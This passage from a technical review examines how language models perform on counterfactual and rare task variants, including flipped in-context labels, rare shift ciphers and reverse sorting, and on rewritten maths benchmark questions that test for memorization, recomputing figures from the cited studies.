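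The three PaLM models provide the cleanest evidence about size because they had the same training data and method. The OpenAI results are harder to interpret because the models also differed in training. Text-davinci-002 had trained on code and human demonstrations, and it followed the flipped labels, while the largest GPT-3 model did not. Miceli-Barone and colleagues list text-davinci-002 at 175 billion parameters, the same as the largest GPT-3 model, so the number of parameters cannot explain the difference between these two models.

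A flat score near 50% can also mean either that a model relies on the familiar meanings or that it cannot do the task at all. The largest GPT-3 model was at chance on duplicate questions and on textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) even with correct labels. It therefore had no above-chance accuracy to lose on them, which held its average near 50%.

### Nonsense labels as a control

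Jerry Wei and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the labels with words such as "foo" and "bar". The model still has to learn from the examples which kind of review gets which label, but the labels have no usual meaning that conflicts with the answer. If the model can do this but cannot follow flipped labels, the labels' usual meaning is the obstacle.

The second-largest of the original InstructGPT models, text-curie-001, scored 94% on film reviews with nonsense labels. With flipped labels, it gave the answer the examples implied about 20% of the time, a drop of 74 points. It could learn a rule from the examples, but usually gave the familiar label when the rule conflicted with it.

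Flipping the labels lowered scores most in medium-sized models like this one. Small models often did badly with nonsense labels too, and the largest did well on both versions. The gap therefore grows and then shrinks as models get larger, which can happen when scores start near a floor and end near a ceiling. On RTE, a textual entailment task, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models stayed around chance even with nonsense labels, and only the largest did well. Part of what larger models gain is therefore the ability to learn any rule from examples, whether or not it conflicts with a familiar one.

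Instruction tuning improved PaLM's results with nonsense labels but made it worse at following flipped ones. Even with 540 billion parameters, Flan-PaLM's accuracy against the original labels did not fall below 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the tuning strengthens both the ability to learn new rules and the tendency to use familiar meanings, but the second more than the first. Since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, this effect cannot be the same for every kind of tuning.

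### Smaller open models

Later results show that models don't have to be very large to follow flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples per prompt. It concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, mainly because its "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in all conditions.

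That override rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed every flipped example perfectly, because a prediction counts as an override only if it equals both the true label and the inverted one. If the true label is "positive", the inverted label is "negative", and no answer can be both. The tasks with three or four labels rotate them so that none stays in place, so no answer can match both labels there either.

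When a task has two labels, an answer that is wrong under the ordinary labels is right under the flipped ones. The scores below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the same paper. They are averages over the five two-label tasks for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with eight examples per prompt.

| Gemma 3 | Default accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Difference in points | Relative loss | Odds ratio |
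|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 74.3% | 46.6% | 27.7 | 37% | 3.3 |
| 4 billion | 80.9% | 29.2% | 51.7 | 64% | 10.3 |
| 12 billion | 84.5% | 40.3% | 44.2 | 52% | 8.1 |

All three measures rise from the smallest model to the middle one, then fall partway back with the largest. This resembles the pattern Jerry Wei and colleagues found with nonsense labels, but the evidence is limited. The smallest model's counterfactual score is close to guessing, and on one of the five tasks, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the gap grew with each increase in model size.

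The untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 followed flipped labels more often than not on three of the five tasks. On film reviews, its accuracy measured against the ordinary labels was 91.9% after eight correct examples and 37.4% after eight flipped ones. The second figure is well below 50%, which Jerry Wei and colleagues treated as the sign of overriding, though this model is far smaller than the ones they credit with that ability. The instruction-tuned version scored 47.4% with flipped examples, so it too followed them less readily than the untuned model.

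Krishna Kumar's prompts may also understate models' ability to follow examples. They begin with an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicts the flipped examples that follow, so a model that gives the ordinary label is still following part of the prompt. Jerry Wei and colleagues used prompts with no such instruction, only inputs and outputs.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared several model architectures, scoring answers against the flipped labels. It reports that flipped examples improved the scores of every model, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. A model can improve without following the new rule on most items, but gains in models this small are evidence against a sharp threshold at a very large size.

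### Copying a label without learning the rule

Examples can override a model's familiar answer without teaching it which input goes with which label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six untuned models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and asked them to label a description of a dog. Accuracy in models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

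The biggest model, Qwen3-8B, had the largest drop, at 86 points. But every model scored close to zero when all the labels were "cat", so the size of the drop depended mainly on how well each model did under balanced labels, and it is not evidence that larger models copy more. When one of the eight labels was "dog", Qwen3-8B scored 42%.

These results make it unlikely that small models fail at flipped labels because they ignore the examples. They can easily copy a label, but copying scores only about 50% when both labels are equally common. A model has to learn the reversed rule to score well below 50% on the ordinary labels.

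Liu also converted the activity at each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers into a prediction. In the middle layers, the correct label, "dog", was ahead on nearly every item even when all the examples were labelled "cat". By layer 14, "cat" had replaced it. The model still computed the familiar answer and then overrode it. This method can be inaccurate, but Liu supported it by copying activity from a run with balanced labels into the run with only "cat" labels, which restored 89% of the lost probability of "dog" when done at five layers. A model can therefore follow the examples while its familiar knowledge remains intact.

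### Why the two trends differ

After a function swap, text-davinci-002 preferred the familiar program on every item, yet most of the labels it gave matched the flipped examples. Because the same model produced both results, the contrast must come at least partly from differences between the two tasks.

Part of the contrast arises because the two tasks were measured differently. Accuracy on the function swap did not fall with size because it was already zero, and only the loss got worse. Jerry Wei and colleagues reported accuracy, which does not measure whether smaller models became more or less confident in their errors. The contrast can be misleading for the GPT-3 family, which had the clearest rise in loss on the function swap but also failed to follow flipped labels at every size. Its results on the two tasks are therefore not opposites.

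Scoring whole programs also makes it harder for the correct answer to outscore the familiar one. If a body uses the swapped functions four times, and the familiar name is 10 times as probable at each place, the body with the familiar names is 10,000 times as probable overall. A label requires only one such choice. But the scoring method does not explain why models prefer the familiar program. When chat models chose between two programs, they still picked the familiar one at least 82% of the time, apart from a few invalid answers.

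Models also tend to follow the familiar usage less when it is less fixed. The loss was smaller when the swapped functions were less standardized, and replacing reversed labels with nonsense words removed most of text-curie-001's errors. On the task of separating subjective from objective sentences, even small models moved towards the flipped labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues do not know why, but those labels may be less strongly linked to the sentences than "positive" is to praise. In GPT-3, however, the loss still grew with model size even for the less standardized functions.

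The number of demonstrations is the better-supported explanation for the opposite trends. A hypothetical case shows how 32 demonstrations could produce one trend and a single statement the other, in the same two models. It assumes that each demonstration multiplies the odds of the new usage by the same factor.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the familiar usage before any redefinition | 1,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
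| Effect of one statement on the odds | 20 times | 40 times |
| Result after the statement | Familiar usage 50 times as likely | Familiar usage 250 times as likely |
| Effect of each example on the odds | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Effect of 32 examples | About 340 times | About 47,000 times |
| Result after the examples | Familiar usage 3 times as likely | New usage 5 times as likely |

The familiar usage is ten times as strong in the large model as in the small one. A single statement redefining a symbol has only twice the effect on the large model, so the large model is more confident in the error. Each labelled example has a slightly larger effect on the large model, and 32 of them together more than offset the stronger familiar usage.

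Experiments support the assumptions behind this example. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that extra examples helped large models more than small ones when the labels were nonsense. In Krishna Kumar's test on film reviews, increasing the number of examples from one to eight raised the share of answers that matched the flipped labels from 10% to 37% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and from 22% to 63% in the untuned Llama. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also found that a model needed substantially more examples to reverse financial sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

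PaLM recovered on Redefine after one random example, so a model does not always need many examples. Examples of a different redefinition may not help, though. Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed text-davinci-003 two correct functions written after a swap of `len` and `print`, then asked it to write a function after a swap of `any` and `all`. It used `any` and `all` in their ordinary senses, and made the same mistake on repeated attempts. The model had to apply the general idea of a swap to new names, whereas 32 reviews with flipped labels all demonstrate the exact rule it must apply.

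Neither 2023 study varied the form of the redefinition while keeping the task the same. An experiment could show a model 32 functions that all use the same swapped pair, or replace the flipped reviews with one sentence saying that the labels are reversed. If the trends with size changed with the form, the number of examples would be the cause, but if they stayed the same for each task, the fixed meanings of Python's function names would be the more likely cause.

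## Common and rare versions of ciphers, acronyms and sorting

In the earlier tasks, the changed version contradicts something familiar, as base 9 contradicts base 10, but a task can also be rare without contradicting anything. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of tasks that are about equally complex, one common in internet text and the other rare. They see the default-counterfactual gap that Wu and colleagues found as one case of a wider pattern, in which models do better at what appears more often in their training text. The common version of a task corresponds to Wu and colleagues' default version, and the rare one to their counterfactual version.

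### One cipher with different shifts

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Decoding a message means counting back the same number of places. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and counting back 13 places turns f into s, g into t, n into a and l into y. With a shift of 12, "stay" becomes "efmk", which is decoded by the same method with one fewer step per letter.

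People on online forums use a cipher shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. This shift is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12 in C4, a large collection of web text. Shifts of 1 and 3 are the next most common, because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts of a shift cipher. The prompt stated the shift and showed one example, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole sentence was right. GPT-4 scored 82% at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and 51% at 13, but below 3% at every other shift. GPT-3.5 scored 21% at 13 and 0% at all the others.

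GPT-4 could usually decode shifts of 1 and 3 but scored 2% at a shift of 2, which is the clearest evidence that frequency matters. The comparison between 13 and 12 is slightly less clean because 13 is half the alphabet, so counting forward gives the same letter as counting back, and a model that goes the wrong way still gets the right answer. Frequency in C4 doesn't fully explain the results, since 13 is the most common shift there but GPT-4 did better at 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents from C4.

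Scoring whole sentences exaggerates the gap. A model that gets each word right 94% of the time would decode 54% of ten-word sentences, while one that gets each word right 68% of the time would decode only 2%. But GPT-4's answers at rare shifts were often far from correct. At a shift of 10, they differed from the right sentence by an average of 68 single-letter edits, compared with 3 at a shift of 13. Some of the wrong answers were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

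### Whether GPT-4 had smaller gaps than GPT-3.5

Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay". Its rare counterpart, an invented language, adds "uv" instead. The common acronym task joins the first letters of seven words, while the rare one joins their second letters. The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, while the rare one multiplies by 7/5 and adds 31.

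The last two columns are calculated from the scores, and a dash marks a score that McCoy and colleagues give only in a chart.

| Common version | Rare version | GPT-3.5: common / rare | GPT-4: common / rare | Difference in points, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Relative loss, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Decoding a shift of 2 | 21% / 0% | 51% / 2% | 21 to 49 | 100% to 96% |
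| Celsius to Fahrenheit | Similar formula with no special use | 60% / 1% | 44% / 0% | 59 to 44 | 98% to 100% |
| Sorting words alphabetically | Reverse alphabetical order | 76% / 15% | 80% / 32% | 61 to 48 | 80% to 60% |
| Acronym from first letters | Acronym from second letters | – | 76% / 3% | 73 (GPT-4) | 96% (GPT-4) |
| Writing Pig Latin | Writing the invented language | – | 39% / 13% | 26 (GPT-4) | 67% (GPT-4) |

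Only the sorting results suggest that the stronger model, GPT-4, had a smaller gap. The gap fell by 13 points with a standard error of about 8, so the drop could be chance, but the fall in relative loss is clearer. On the formulas, the gap shrank only because GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on the common version. On the cipher, the gap more than doubled because GPT-3.5 already had low accuracy on the common version, which kept its gap small.

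McCoy and colleagues study the effect of scale by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which they describe as similar but smaller. They conclude that scale may raise scores without fully removing their dependence on frequency. Both models show this dependence, but they differ in more than size, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Checking that the rare version is not just harder

Reverse alphabetical order might be harder for reasons other than rarity, so McCoy and colleagues also had the models sort numbers. In C4, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as its reverse, but ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending numbers and 80% on descending ones, so reversing the order does not in itself reduce accuracy much.

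Variants of Pig Latin provide an even closer comparison because they differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these variants respectively in the Pile, a large text collection. GPT-4's accuracy at writing them rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. Changing one letter hardly affects the difficulty, so frequency is the most likely cause.

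The two acronym tasks are less well matched. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a set of test words, so it had the information it needed, but finding the second letter of a word may still take an extra step compared with finding the first.

### Three more models

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and used a shift of 12 as the rare cipher. All five models did significantly better on the common versions of sorting and acronyms. On the ciphers, Llama 3 and Gemini scored near zero at every shift, so there was almost no gap between common and rare shifts to measure. Smaller open models scored zero on most tasks.

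Claude 3 also did best at a shift of 13, but it decoded some rare shifts well, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign of a more general decoding method. If a model learned each shift separately, adding training text would close the gap between common and rare shifts very slowly, because it would take over 100 times as much text for a shift of 12 to appear as often as 13 does now. A model that learned to count back any number of places could close the gap without more examples of each shift.

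### Probable and improbable answers

Accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was, even when the task stayed the same. McCoy and colleagues made sentences less probable by replacing some of their words, and less probable still by then shuffling the words, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a shuffled one.

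They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message. The second is how likely that answer is as text, regardless of the message. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a first factor of zero, so the second has no effect. A model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several answers remain possible and the second factor can lead the model to choose the more familiar text.

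In one test sentence, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose the coded letters favour "chanted" by 100 to 1, but "changed" is 500 times as likely in that sentence. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 for "changed". As on Memo Trap, a larger model could make fewer such errors even if its bias towards familiar wording were just as strong, because it decodes the cipher more reliably. A rare shift makes decoding less reliable, so these errors become more likely. This would explain why GPT-4 produced famous quotations when it could not decode the message.

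In the acronym task, GPT-4's accuracy depended less on the probability of the answer than GPT-3.5's did. When the letters spelled a rare word instead of a common one, accuracy fell from 39% to 18% in GPT-3.5 but only from 76% to 67% in GPT-4. The drop is smaller in GPT-4 whether measured as a difference, a relative loss or an odds ratio, and each score comes from 1,000 items. This is the clearest improvement between the two models, though it concerns rare answers to a common task rather than a rare task.

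### What a chain of thought changes

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, examined the shift cipher in more detail with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They encoded single seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", at all 25 shifts. The prompt gave one worked example of decoding a letter at a time and then writing out the whole word.

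Without these steps, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. With them, it averaged 32%. Three influences on accuracy remained:

- **Frequency.** Accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.
- **Answer probability.** At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable strings.
- **Number of steps.** Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. A model can undo a shift of 25 by moving one place forward, so the number of places it must count is the smaller of the shift and 26 minus the shift.

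All three factors remained significant when included in the same regression, and the other two models showed similar trends. The effect of the number of steps suggests that GPT-4 was carrying out a procedure, with errors, because a model that only recalled answers would not be expected to do better at shifts that need less counting.

In McCoy and colleagues' 2023 experiments, GPT-4 with a chain of thought no longer did significantly better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 2, but it still did better at 13 than at 12. A shift of 2 needs so little counting that writing out the steps can make up for its rarity.

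GPT-4 was almost perfect when the same puzzle used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. Its accuracy also depended on writing the intermediate letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level it had without any steps.

The final answers did not always follow from the steps. The table shows results for 100 words or strings in each row.

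| Shift | Correct answer | All written steps right | Final answer right | Final answer right after wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Common word | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |
| 4 | Common word | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |

GPT-4 wrote fully correct steps more often at a shift of 4, which needs less counting, but gave more correct final answers at a shift of 13, the common cipher. The common cipher's advantage therefore arose mostly when GPT-4 turned its steps into an answer. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 it could combine the written steps with decoding the word directly. This direct decoding can't rely only on remembered words, since GPT-4 also recovered 19 nonsense strings after faulty steps. The model may have learned which letter replaces which.

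The probability of the answer also mattered mainly when GPT-4 moved from the steps in its chain of thought to its final answer. It had little effect on the steps themselves, but at a shift of 4, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer after correct steps for 14 of the nonsense strings and 7 of the common words.

Prabhakar and colleagues also say that final answers were generally less accurate than the written steps. In these counts, that is true only for nonsense strings at a shift of 4, so the benefit of correcting faulty steps may be uncommon at other shifts.

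### o1 and training for reasoning

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to solve problems with a long chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the preview version on five of the original pairs and found that the gap between common and rare versions almost disappeared. On acronyms, GPT-4 had scored 76% with first letters and 3% with second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

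Scores so close to the maximum can hide a gap, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", which forced o1 to compare later letters, it sorted substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On the ciphers, it decoded shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answers were ordinary sentences, but did better at 13 when the answers were less probable. Training had reduced, but not eliminated, o1's dependence on how common a task is.

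The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On ciphers, o1's accuracy fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable, a relative loss of 49%. GPT-4's accuracy without a chain of thought fell from 51% to 13%, a relative loss of 75%. The absolute difference was larger for o1 (45 points, against 38 for GPT-4), as was the odds ratio (13 against 7), but with sets of about 100 sentences both increases could be due to chance.

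These results are evidence about reasoning training more than about size. OpenAI has not disclosed how large o1 is, so nobody can attribute the improvement to more parameters. Its training is known to differ in a way that should help with this kind of task, and it uses more computation on each answer. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which McCoy and colleagues treat as an increase in size, left large gaps on the same pairs.

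The comparison still does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the original test items had been public for about a year and o1 may differ from GPT-4 in its training text as well as its method. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a base model for reasoning, leave another copy without that training, and score both on the common and rare versions. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether size also has an effect.

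### Counting tokens when accuracy is equal

OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports how many tokens it contains. On ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, although its accuracy on the two was nearly identical. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable, in all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues tested this.

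Token counts can reveal such a difference because the length of the reasoning can still differ once accuracy reaches 100% on both versions. Suppose a model solves the common version on 90% of attempts and the rare version on 60%, and that it checks each attempt and retries until one is right. If its checks are perfect, it reaches 100% accuracy on both, but it needs an average of 1.1 attempts (1/0.9) on the common version and 1.7 (1/0.6) on the rare one. The rare version then takes 50% more tokens, and a user would notice a difference only in time and cost.

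A longer chain of thought does not always mean that a task is unfamiliar to the model. To find the second letter of each word, o1 may have to spell the words out, which takes more text however familiar the method is. Similar token counts also don't rule out a gap in accuracy, since o1 used about the same number of tokens for both orders on the original sorting lists, but a gap appeared on harder lists. It also used similar numbers of tokens for the two versions of Pig Latin and of the formula.

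### Reasoning models from 2025

Later tests also suggest that reasoning models have trouble with improbable answers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used shift ciphers that decode to random nonsense. QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, scored no more than 8% at a shift of 3 and zero at shifts of 6 and 9. It often treated the non-English output as a possible mistake and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. A shift of 3 is one of the most common, so the cipher's rarity alone does not explain the low score there.

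On a single decoding example, DeepSeek-R1 produced a very long chain of thought that contained similar doubts but reached the right answer. When it encoded a text with a shift of 3, its intermediate steps were correct but its final answer was wrong. GPT-4 made a similar error on some of Prabhakar and colleagues' nonsense strings. One example of each task is too few to estimate how often this happens.

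*CipherBank* (2025) tested decryption in models including o1 and R1, and found that all of them often got names wrong in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from the surrounding text, so the low probability of the answers could explain these errors, but so could the difficulty of the ciphers. Neither result comes from comparing a common shift with an equally complex rare one on matched text, which is needed to measure the gap in newer models.

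## Rewritten examination questions in mathematics and medicine

Developers report their models' scores on public examination questions. Copies of these questions circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training, sometimes with their solutions. To find out how much this helps, researchers rewrite the questions and compare a model's accuracy on the original and rewritten versions. A drop in accuracy can mean different things depending on how the questions were changed.

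### Three ways to change a known question

The invented problem below shows three kinds of change. The last column assumes the model remembers the original problem and its solution, which is to subtract one from the number of pieces.

| Version | Question | Right answer | What memory of the original gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How many cuts divide a straight rope into 4 pieces? | 3 | 3 |
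| New numbers | How many cuts divide a straight rope into 7 pieces? | 6 | 3 from the remembered answer, 6 from the remembered method |
| New question of the same kind | Ana has 9 eggs and breaks 1. How many are whole? | 8 | Nothing useful |
| Edit that breaks the solution | How many cuts divide a closed loop of rope into 4 pieces? | 4 | 3 |

A model that has memorized only the answer to a question fails when the numbers are changed, but one that has memorized the method still succeeds. The question about eggs takes as much arithmetic as the original but has nothing to do with rope, so remembering the original neither helps nor misleads the model.

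The loop is the only fully counterfactual version, because the remembered method gives a wrong answer for it. Counting the pieces after each cut is a more general method that works on both ropes. The loop is also no harder than the straight rope, whereas real examination questions are difficult to rewrite without making them harder.

Most early tests changed only the numbers or names. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to vary both in school word problems, and found that such superficial changes can lower accuracy. Functional MATH, also from 2024, varied the numbers in competition problems. In models no stronger than GPT-4, accuracy was 58% to 80% lower, in relative terms, than on the original problems.

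### New questions that match an old test

GSM-Symbolic is based on problems from GSM8k, a set that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k in number of steps and size of answers. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

The new problems in GSM1k were probably no harder than the old ones in GSM8k. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on text from before GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets. A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8k is therefore good evidence that a model had benefited from seeing GSM8k or similar problems.

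The largest drop was about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and the French developer Mistral's models showed a drop at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so to a lesser extent. The drop did not shrink with size in Xwin-Math, where it was 6.0 points with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 with 13 billion, or in Phi, where it was 5.1 points in phi-1.5 and 6.3 in the larger phi-2. Each of these drops has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences are too small to show that the drop grew with size.

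The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept GSM8k out of the training text for its largest model alone. They suggest instead that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them before.

If so, the drop can disappear while the amount of memorized text stays the same. Suppose that a model recalls the answers to a share m of the old problems, and solves all other problems, old or new, with accuracy a. Then:

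accuracy on old problems = m + (1 − m) × a

drop on new problems = m × (1 − a)

If a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the original problems, its score drops by 10 points on the new problems if it can solve half of them, and by 1 point if it can solve 95%. The stronger model has memorized as many answers, but it could have worked out nearly all of them anyway. The strongest models' scores barely drop, which is good evidence that they can solve such problems but weak evidence about how much they have memorized.

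Memorization probably explains part of the drop in the other models. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But even these models could solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2 solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is over 25 times its size.

### Edits that break the known solution

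Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, compared two kinds of edit on the same problems. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a public set based on American high-school competitions, and had doctoral students edit each one twice, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method still works after the simple edit, which usually changes a number, but not after the hard edit. Both edits change the answer.

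In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The original task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Three people in consecutive seats meet this condition only if the one in the middle presents second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the problem as the original and answered 1/12.

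The table shows seven of the 18 models tested. The last three columns compare the original problems with the hard edits and are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Difference in points | Relative loss | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 | 17% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 | 15% | 3.4 |
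| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% | 21.2 | 27% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 | 41% | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 | 40% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 26.5 | 73% | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 15.8 | 57% | 2.8 |

Across all 18 models, the median drop was 1.6 points after a simple edit and 21 points after a hard one. The drops after simple edits were far smaller than those in Functional MATH, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models are more robust to changed numbers.

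The models with the best original scores lost the smallest share of their accuracy on the hard edits, but their odds ratios were no lower than those of the weaker models. These results do not isolate the effect of size, because the 18 models do not include a series of known sizes from one family. The closest to such a series is the pair o1-preview and o1-mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed, and their drops were almost the same (15.4 and 15.8 points). No one appears to have published this comparison for several sizes of a model family from 2026.

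The simple edits give the clearest sign of memorization. Huang and colleagues used problems from both the training and test sets of MATH. MetaMath, a 13-billion-parameter mathematics model, solved 32% of the original training problems but only 7% after a simple edit. On the test problems, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the edited versions. Most of MetaMath's score on the original training problems therefore came from having seen them or something very similar.

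### How much of the drop comes from the old solution

The large drop after hard edits is more difficult to interpret because the edited problems require more advanced mathematics. Some involve higher-degree polynomials or numbers too large for a solver to try every case.

The wrong answers partly show how much the models relied on memory. For all but three models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits matched the answer to the original problem. The exceptions were o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were among the four most accurate models on these edits. But this count misses cases in which a model applied the old method to the new numbers and got a different wrong answer. Huang and colleagues also read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed 40% and 25% of them, respectively, to memorized solutions.

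They conclude that memorization will become the next bottleneck, since stronger models make fewer errors of other kinds. That may be right, but memorization can account for a larger share of a model's errors without causing more of them. O1-mini failed 21.5% of the hard edits and Claude 61.3%. If the shares from the 20 errors hold for all of them, o1-mini failed about 9 problems in a hundred because of memorized solutions, and Claude about 15. Both the shares and the difference between them are imprecise because so few errors were examined.

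Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. This helped nearly all models on the simple edits. On the hard edits, most models gained less than 5 points because the example corrected some answers but made others wrong. They report that the example misled large commercial models more often (18% to 40%) than small open ones (4% to 15%).

These percentages seem to be relative to each model's original number of errors, which would make large models look easier to mislead than they are. With o1-mini's accuracy, a model gets 219 of the 279 problems right and 60 wrong. If the example causes new errors equal to 20% of those 60, the model loses 12 correct answers, or about 5% of those it had. With the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model gets 28 right and 251 wrong. New errors equal to only 4% of those 251 would lose it 10 correct answers, more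 than a third of those it had. The share of correct answers that each model lost would be a better measure of how easily an old solution misleads it.

Easier problems would help show whether models fail because they rely on memory or because the rewritten questions are harder. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes another 2025 benchmark, which uses images and text and changes key conditions in simple reasoning problems. Its creators found that models tended to recite solutions to these problems too.

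### Replacing the right option with "none of the above"

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left multiple-choice questions unchanged but replaced the right option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. As a control, they kept the right option and added "none of the above" as an extra wrong one. They tested six open models, with and without a chain of thought, on mathematics problems from MathQA and school science questions from SciQ.

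Replacing the right option lowered accuracy by a median of 34.6 points, and the drop was statistically significant in all 24 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Adding a wrong option lowered it by a median of only 1.2 points. A chain of thought reduced the drop for some models on MathQA, but a large drop remained on SciQ. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on seeing the right option.

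A model can show this dependence without having memorized the question. It may choose the most plausible option without having established that it is right, which works only when the right option is listed. It may also tend to avoid "none of the above", whether or not it is right. The control cannot rule this out, because a model that never chose "none of the above" would lose all its accuracy when that was the right answer and none when it was an extra wrong option.

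The test included Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues plot the results for each size but do not report a trend in the drop. MathQA without a chain of thought is poorly suited to showing one, because the three models scored only 26%, 32% and 47% on the ordinary questions, so the smaller models' scores had less room to fall. SciQ allows a fairer comparison, because the models scored 87%, 94% and 95% on it.

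On a broader set of 24 benchmarks, Wang and colleagues do report that larger models improve more reliably in knowledge than in reasoning. They report that Gemma 3 gains substantially in knowledge from its smallest size to its largest, but only modestly in reasoning. This would fit the view that size helps mainly by improving recall.

For Gemma 3, however, the contrast comes mostly from how they scaled the scores. They set the lowest average on each dimension to 0 and the highest to 1, which magnifies differences in knowledge because those averages span a narrower range. In ordinary percentages, calculated from their results without a chain of thought, the average knowledge score rose from about 56% to 71% and the average reasoning score from about 49% to 64%, gains of about 15 points each.

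### Medical questions that models could reconstruct

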